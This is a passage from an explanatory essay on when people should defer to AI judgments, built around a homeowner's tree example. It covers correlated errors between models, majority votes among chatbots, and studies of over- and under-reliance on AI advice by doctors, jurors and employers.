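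*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) points out that preemption looks especially odd when you and the authority already agree. The homeowner would have to stop relying on good reasons for a belief that the program has just confirmed. Katherine Dormandy argues that your own good reason and the authority's opinion together usually support a belief better than the opinion alone. Preemptionists reply that this counts your reason twice if the authority has already used it. How much your reason adds depends on how independent it is of the authority's opinion.

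Weighing can also change the answer when more people give their views. Suppose two neighbours, each as good a judge as the homeowner, also look at the tree. If all three independently disagree with the program, the odds that its answer is right are 9 × (3/7)³, or about 0.71 to 1, which is a probability of only 41%. Someone who had dismissed each neighbour as less reliable than the program would keep a belief that is probably false.

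### Can you tell when to make an exception?

Lackey also argues that you would be right more often if you followed an authority except when you know it is wrong, rather than every time.

Suppose the homeowner saw the roots lift during a storm, which a photograph would not show the program. If she had evidence this good about 100 of the 1,000 trees, and was right about 99 of them where the program was right about 90, overruling it on those trees would raise her total from 900 to 909. If she were right about only 70, her total would fall to 880. She should overrule the program only on kinds of cases where she is more accurate than it is.

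Preemptionists allow some exceptions too. Zagzebski says that if your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you can stop treating her as an authority. Lackey objects that the advice seems absurd only because of other things you know about pills, and preemption was supposed to keep you from using that knowledge.

Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. You look up on a clear night and see nothing. They say you may rely on your eyes because, once you can answer the question as well as the astronomer can, it no longer belongs to her domain. Jäger finds an odd consequence in this view. If you did see the comet, the astronomer would lose her authority over you by having predicted it correctly.

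A strange answer doesn't by itself justify an exception. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann notes that some outrageous expert judgments are true. The physicists whose answer keys disagreed with GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong to trust their first solutions. Grundmann suggests that laypeople ask whether other authorities disagree, whether the expert has made a logical mistake, and whether the claim implies something false in another field. These checks are useful, but they don't cover the homeowner's best evidence, which is what she saw in the storm.

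### When you and the AI make the same mistakes

So far the errors have been independent. But the homeowner and the program may both overlook a fungus that rots ash trees from the inside. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two sources are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

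Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. With error rates of 10% and 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Chance the AI is right if you agree | Chance the AI is right if you disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.51 (the highest possible) | 88% | 100% |

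At a correlation of about 0.33, the homeowner's agreement or disagreement with the program is no evidence of whether it is right. Above that, her agreement is slight evidence against it. The reason is clearest in the last row, where she makes every mistake the program makes and many others of her own, so whenever the two disagree, the mistake must be hers.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives a more general account of the third row. A second person's agreement with the first is useful only if she is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong. Goldman calls someone who fails this test a "non-discriminating reflector". For example, if a guru's thousand followers believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no support for his opinion, however accurate he is.

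The same applies to the neighbours. If all three condemn the tree because they believe every leaning tree is dangerous, and they always reach the same verdict, their opinions count as one. The program's answer is then 79% likely to be right, rather than 41%.

The homeowner probably doesn't know the correlation, but she can ask what each opinion is based on. Her judgment is more independent of the program's if she tapped the trunk and listened than if she looked at the same photograph. The overlap is less obvious when someone checks a chatbot's answer against a common belief, since the chatbot may have learned the same mistake from text that people wrote.

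### Lange's four conditions

Lange believes that several objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Any authority can overlook something that a layperson knows, but an AI system's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons. A closed community can teach its members to trust the wrong authorities, and an AI system can do this less visibly when it also selects what people see. A patient who replaces her own reasons with a doctor's opinion can often work out roughly how the doctor reasoned, but she can't do this from an AI system's output alone.

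The first two objections are mainly about people trusting AI systems more than the systems deserve. They don't show that following a system that really is more accurate is a mistake. Jäger similarly argues that the leaders in Lackey's example of white supremacists who trust their leaders aren't genuine authorities, because they don't know better than their followers. He admits that this doesn't help people who have already chosen the wrong authorities.

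Lange also says that AI systems lack the signs of failure that people show, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Many chatbots now give reasons and state how confident they are, but these may be uninformative. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored texts on measures such as political risk. About 30% of the scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80, and a model's confidence barely predicted whether its score would differ from the consensus. A score that differs from the consensus may still be right, but confidence that hardly varies is of little use as a warning.

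Lange's own rule is that users should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds, and otherwise defer. The homeowner could apply them as follows:

| Reason to withhold deference | What she can check herself | What she may need help with |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Whether the maker tested it on ash trees and phone photographs | Whether the tests included trees with this disease |
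| The system shows bias or recurring errors | Published error reports | Finding a pattern, since she has only one tree |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | Whether a tree surgeon wants to fell the tree | How accurate the tree surgeon is |
| She has evidence that the system probably didn't consider | Whether the roots lifted after the photograph | Whether that matters for this kind of tree |

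Laypeople are best placed to apply the last condition because they know things about their own lives that no database contains. Lange suggests giving the AI the new information and asking again. The homeowner should describe the roots without saying what she thinks they mean, since a chatbot may simply agree with her.

The first condition is hard to check because a program's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it deserves deference on a particular question. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) notes that expertise covers a whole field, while authority depends on how well founded a belief is on one question. A program may therefore deserve deference about oaks but not about a diseased ash.

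Lange presents the rule as a total evidence view, but its last step is close to preemption because, if none of the conditions holds, the homeowner adopts the program's answer and her own opinion has no effect on how sure she should be. The third condition also misses the case of the three dissenters. The rule would let her defer because none of them is as reliable as the program, even though together they make its answer more likely wrong than right.

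Yet she can't apply the fourth condition without comparing her own evidence with what the program had, which Zagzebski's version of preemption would not allow. The rule is therefore best understood as preemption with exceptions, which she could notice only if she were still weighing the evidence. It is a sensible shortcut for someone with no time to estimate anybody's accuracy. Someone with good estimates, such as a hospital with records of both its doctors and its software, can do better by combining the verdicts.

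Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify for this kind of deference. They would need sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions holds. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close. Users can still weigh the verdicts of other systems with their own judgment, because even a source that is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds that its verdict is correct by 1.5.

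### Two AI systems that disagree

Suppose the homeowner sends her photographs to two chatbots, and one answers that the tree is safe while the other answers that it should come down. If the chatbots are equally accurate, their answers cancel out, even if one company trained both, and her own 70% opinion decides the matter. Preemption can't settle this case, because choosing between two authorities requires weighing them.

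Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts when she can't judge the subject herself. He suggests looking at their arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests and their track records.

When two human experts debate, it is a good sign if one answers every objection and the other can't. It is a weaker sign with chatbots, because they can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection. Goldman had already warned that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating. The homeowner should look instead for claims she can check. If one chatbot relies on a crack in the bark, she can go outside and see whether it is there.

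Test scores and rankings are the closest thing AI systems have to credentials, but anyone relying on them should check who or what graded the answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models to grade others' answers. The grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given.

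Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If a tree-felling firm runs one of the chatbots, the homeowner has a reason to prefer the other.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. AI systems can be tested without waiting. If the local council has photographs of trees that its workers later cut open, it can run both systems on them and count the mistakes.

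*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions this whole approach to conflicting experts. Its objections are most persuasive when a novice has only the experts' words to go on. The council's test avoids this difficulty because someone has cut the trees open.

### How much is agreement between AI systems worth?

The homeowner might try to break the tie by asking five more chatbots. This would work well if the chatbots' errors were independent, but there is much evidence that they are not.

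Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had been guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because of shared errors and partly because a majority of weaker models can outvote the best one.

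Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of AI models counts as. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. In general, *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* count as about *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 votes. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.6.

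When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. But the right answer was defined as the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings that most people rejected. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that classified pupils' difficulties in maths lessons agreed with one another more than with the human experts. Again, the models may have shared a mistake or seen something the experts missed, and counting votes can't show which.

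Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims, partly by reading their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on another measure that share rose slightly. A more accurate second model is usually a better choice than one chosen only because it comes from a different company.

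A second AI opinion is still worth having. If two systems are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is about 99% likely to be right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for written answers, it is 96% likely to be right. That is clearly better than 90%, though the shared answer is wrong about three times as often as with independent errors.

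Asking the same model repeatedly is a worse test of whether its answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on hard science questions. Even when at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that anyone can try without knowing the right answer. The homeowner can ask each system whether the tree is safe to leave standing and, in a separate chat, whether it is unsafe. If both systems answer yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. Consistent answers prove much less, since both systems can still give the same wrong verdict. To rule that out, she needs someone with different evidence, such as the specialist with the drill.

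### Do value questions need a different rule?

Suppose the drill shows that the tree is sound, but it shades a neighbour's vegetable garden and owls nest in it. The homeowner asks a chatbot whether she ought to cut it down. She can no longer do the arithmetic, because nobody knows how often the chatbot is right about such questions. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that there is no independent and uncontroversial way to check who gets moral questions right. The council has no test for how much the owls matter compared with the vegetables, as it does for rot when it cuts open a tree.

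Lackey's solution is to treat experts as advisers. You can tell which of two advisers explains the issues clearly, listens to your concerns and considers other views, even if you can't tell which one is right. This works fairly well for the ethics consultants who help families in hospitals, but it is a poor way to choose a chatbot, because developers can train a model to sound clear, patient and open-minded whether or not its advice is good.

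A chatbot may still be a good source on what Goldman calls secondary questions, which concern the existing arguments and evidence. It can list the considerations on each side, and people who hold each view can check whether the chatbot has represented their view fairly. It can also answer factual questions that the decision depends on, such as whether pruning would let in enough light. The homeowner then has to decide how much each consideration matters.

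Deferring to someone else's moral judgment can sometimes make sense. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If she weighed the colleague's opinion against her own, her bias could affect the weighing. Similarly, a homeowner who would have a better view without the tree has reason to suspect her own reasoning. She could describe the dispute to a chatbot without revealing which neighbour she is, then again as if she were the other one. If the advice changes with her role, she should not treat it as neutral.

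Weighing your own judgment with an AI's can also benefit the people being judged, even if it makes your decisions no more accurate. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. But employers can reasonably disagree about whether a long career break matters, for example, and when similar models make that judgment for everyone, an applicant they rank low can be rejected everywhere. An employer who also uses her own idea of a good candidate may hire no better on average, but she might interview someone the other 19 turned down.

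## How well do people weigh AI advice in practice?

An employer who weighs her own idea of a good candidate against a model's ranking will choose better only if she can sometimes tell when the model is wrong. Researchers call this skill appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, uses a definition that requires people to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

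Researchers need to measure the two errors separately because one overall score can hide them. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, a user who accepts all its advice will also be right 90% of the time, without judging any of it. Both measures require a correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may not have one. Most experiments therefore use diagnoses, forecasts and other questions with checkable answers, and we know much less about how people handle an AI system's contestable judgments.

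### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Early findings seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people watched forecasts being made by a statistical algorithm, a human, both, or neither. They then chose whether the algorithm's or the human's future forecasts would determine their earnings. Those who had seen the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

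Aversion to algorithms can lead to worse forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer forecasting errors, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

In six experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They estimated a quantity from a picture, or predicted how popular a song would be or whether two people would be attracted to each other. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

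Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate of this bias in medicine comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists went from 82% to 46%.

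These results are easier to reconcile if we look at what people knew about the machine. Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Logg's were responding to a label that gave the source of the advice. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten perfect suggestions. People also tend to accept advice from software that an experimenter describes as highly competent, and to reject it from software described as worse than a human. The alternative matters too, since people may prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but not to their own judgment.

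### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average score of people with AI at about the 41st percentile of scores for the better of people alone or AI alone.

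People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Tasks that required choosing between fixed options also showed losses, while tasks that required creating content, such as text or images, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

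Someone who checks an AI that is more accurate than she is can make its results worse, even if she is good at spotting its mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 95 questions out of 100 right and she corrects four of its five mistakes. She will still end up with fewer correct answers than the AI if she overrides more than four of the 95 it got right.

The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents found and read the studies, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so they may have missed some that the agents misread. But the result is close to the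 earlier one, even though almost none of the studies overlap.

Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, because a manager often doesn't know beforehand which will do better, and picking the higher of two measured averages slightly overstates how well the better one performs. But it is the relevant comparison for a hospital that already has an accurate program and is deciding whether doctors should be able to overrule it.

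*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) gives a more hopeful account, partly because it uses "synergy" to mean an improvement over people alone. People who worked with GPT-4o or a much weaker model improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average. They improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. In a second dataset, where people received one-way advice, they gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. Conversation may help because a chatbot with the wrong final answer can still supply a useful fact or step. But the two datasets may differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of conversation.

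### What happens when doctors use language models?

Medicine has some of the best trials of how people use AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

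More recent trials have found clearer benefits. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors multiple-choice questions. Each doctor answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing one from CORA, a system that searches and cites medical sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Chanda and colleagues measured appropriate reliance, meaning how often doctors accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Doctors switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. They therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they often rejected correct advice or abandoned correct answers of their own.

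We can also calculate CORA's accuracy alone from the published counts. The doctors' first answers were right in 521 of 736 cases, and CORA was wrong in 48 of those. It was right in 171 of the 215 cases that the doctors first got wrong. CORA was therefore right in 473 + 171 = 644 cases, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have done better by accepting all its answers. If they had always known whether to believe CORA or themselves, they would have been right in 692 cases, or 94%.

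The table compares these trials with two experiments from the 2024 analysis, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 | 74% | 16 points above doctors alone | 76% |
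| Dermatology questions with CORA | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |

Only the bird-watchers outperformed their AI system, both when they worked alone and when they used its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

Open-ended cases are closer to a doctor's daily work. A later update to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from April 2026 in which 101 US doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but these plans still scored below those of leading models working alone.

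Many doctors hardly used the AI. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 or another AI tool through the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they often left good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their own and the model's. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because the grading program often counted a step as missing if the writer had only implied it, and busy doctors may not write down obvious steps.

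*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of the gain disappeared. Junior doctors may need the tool most but also be least able to notice when it is wrong, as in Dratsch's study.

### Explanations, citations and visible reasoning

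Designers often hope that an explanation will help users catch mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this with an AI system that drew on several kinds of data and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall advice, while others also saw the advice based on each kind of data, an explanation, or both. People were right to follow or override the advice in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9% when they saw both additions.

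People had only become more willing to follow the system, and were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Across all the groups, they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%.

This may also be why the two meta-analyses differ on explanations. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly affected how well people and AI did together, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. If explanations mainly make people follow advice more often, they will raise accuracy when the AI is usually right and lower it when the AI is usually wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not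 remove the effect.

Citations have a similar weakness, since they can persuade doctors even when the AI's answer is wrong. When CORA was right and a doctor was wrong, the doctor switched 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 34% if none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their correct answer 35% of the time with apparent support for CORA's answer, compared with 92% without it.

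The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the citations, though the citations sometimes misled them. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 cases. The doctors also judged the citations themselves, so a doctor who already found a wrong answer plausible may have read its sources more generously.

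Many chatbots now display their written reasoning, known as a chain of thought, or a summary of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this text encourages people to defer to AI for bad reasons. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system sound like a person thinking. If users also believe that AI is smarter than they are, they may let its apparent reasoning replace their own. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and trainers should discourage people from asking models for reasons.

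This is a conceptual argument, and Lack and colleagues ran no experiment to test it. They acknowledge that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. Their evidence comes mostly from studies of other kinds of explanation. In one, some clinicians who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, explanations, some written by language models, led laypeople to accept more wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

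The worry is reasonable, especially since the displayed reasoning may not be what produced the answer. But the recommendation goes too far, because the reasoning can contain claims a reader can check, as the bank did with the supposed pen lift in Maria's signature. Hiding the reasoning would make the chatbot less persuasive but would also remove a way to catch its errors. A better test would show people the same right and wrong answers with and without the reasoning, then measure how often they accepted each.

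Fluent writing is also a poor guide to expertise. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A system this persuasive could persuade people of false conclusions as well as true ones, so finding a chatbot's argument convincing is weak evidence that it is correct.

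### How do jurors respond?

Jurors who can't assess the science themselves have little to judge an expert's testimony by except how satisfying the explanation is. In *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors rated how satisfying they found a human expert's explanation. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of a verdict in line with the expert's testimony by 1.88, which would raise a 50% chance of such a verdict to 65%. Whether the expert had a doctorate made no significant difference. A language model can easily produce a satisfying explanation, so the same tendency could make jurors trust it too much.

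The ideal experiment would give jurors the same conclusion from a human expert, from ordinary software and from AI. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) came fairly close in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*. They had 569 people read testimony about an attempted robbery in which only a bullet comparison linked the defendant to the crime. Some read only a firearms examiner's opinion. Others also read that an algorithm had reached the same conclusion, along with testimony from someone who had helped develop it.

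Participants in every group rated the evidence and the examiner so highly that the algorithm had little room to make a difference. The algorithm also always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment could not show whether jurors would believe the examiner or the algorithm if the two disagreed.

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* compared human judges with AI. In two experiments, each with more than 1,700 Japanese participants, people chose sentences in two murder cases after seeing judgments from human judges or AI. They showed no preference for deferring to the human judges, even with mitigating circumstances. This is some evidence against the idea that people always want a human to decide difficult moral questions, but a judge's view of a sentence differs from an expert's opinion about evidence.

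People may be more sceptical of a machine when it accuses someone. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI's accusations even when it was confident. Roth worries instead that jurors will miss a machine's errors because it looks objective. Both could be right, since people might resist a machine's judgment that someone is lying but readily accept its analysis of a fingerprint.

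Jurors may also fail to distinguish strong machine evidence from weak. Rogers and Vanderplas describe an experiment by Garrett and colleagues on a program that calculates likelihood ratios for fingerprints. Jurors gave similar estimates of the chance that the defendant was the source of the print whether the ratio was 10 or 100,000. If the odds were even beforehand, a ratio of 10 would leave a 9% chance that he was not the source, while a ratio of 100,000 would leave a chance of about 1 in 100,000.

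The way an expert presents a number can help people understand it. In an experiment by Koehler, people had to say how many residents of a city of 500,000 would match a DNA profile by chance. About 61% got it right when the match rate was given as a frequency, such as 1 in 1,000, compared with 42% when it was given as a probability, such as 0.1%.

The participants in all these studies knew that their decisions would not send anyone to prison. Rogers and Vanderplas's participants took about 18 minutes, read a transcript instead of watching witnesses, and never discussed the case with other jurors. Real jurors have more reason to concentrate, and one sceptical juror can persuade the others to reconsider.

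### Which remedies have worked?

The easiest remedy for a court is to warn jurors. Jurs and DeVito (2024), in *Machines Like Me*, propose telling them that an AI opinion is only one part of the analysis and is only as good as the method behind it. This advice is sensible but untested.

Experiments with human experts suggest that a warning could backfire. The US National Institute of Justice describes a mock trial in which a forensic expert conceded that the analysis might contain errors. The concession made jurors value bite-mark evidence less but find fingerprint analysis more credible. Jurors who already trust a technique may take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty. A judge would do better to explain a particular weakness, such as a face-search program's error rate on blurred photographs.

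In *Individual versus group decision making*, cross-examination that exposed flaws in a weak study made mock jurors more sensitive to the quality of the science. Part of the benefit came from more productive deliberation, which may be why some experiments without deliberation found no effect. This is another reason to require a live expert who can be cross-examined when AI evidence depends on a disputed choice.

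Showing people a system's track record can lead them to trust it too little or too much. Dietvorst's participants saw an algorithm outperform a human and still became less willing to use it. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row and then followed wrong ones. A track record would probably be more useful if it showed the user's error rate next to the system's for each kind of case. A doctor could then see where she should overrule the system, instead of just judging it good or bad overall.

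Asking people to decide before they see the advice gives them a judgment of their own to compare with it. Lack and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that design features that force people to think can reduce over-reliance. But people tend to prefer tools that demand less of them, so a busy office might soon switch such features off. Deciding first is also not enough, since the doctors in the CORA study all did so and still gave up a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

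The order of opinions may matter less in some kinds of work. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

There is less evidence that training helps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model if they also receive training in AI. A trial would have to measure how often doctors reject wrong advice, as well as how often they accept good advice, to show that training improves their judgment. If the AI was usually right, a course that only made doctors more willing to accept its advice would also improve their scores.

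A more promising approach is to combine independent human and AI judgments instead of asking people to judge each piece of advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. For example, a radiologist and a program could read each scan separately, so that a fluent explanation from the program can't sway the radiologist. The hospital could then use a fixed rule to combine their answers and send serious disagreements to a second radiologist.

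Organisations can also divide the work between people and AI. In the 2026 meta-analysis, the two did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The doctors in Wu's trial might have benefited if GPT-5.4 had listed possible steps and they had been required to accept or reject each one. This would have kept them from forgetting a good suggestion while still letting them reject a bad one.

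Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how people behave after months of using a system. Dratsch's invented product was wrong in 12 of its last 40 suggestions, and the system in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* was wrong a quarter of the time. A good medical program might make a serious mistake once in several hundred cases, so a doctor could get used to agreeing with it long before she saw one. Her hospital could test whether she still notices mistakes by occasionally adding practice cases with deliberately wrong advice, and telling her the correct answer before anyone could act on that advice.
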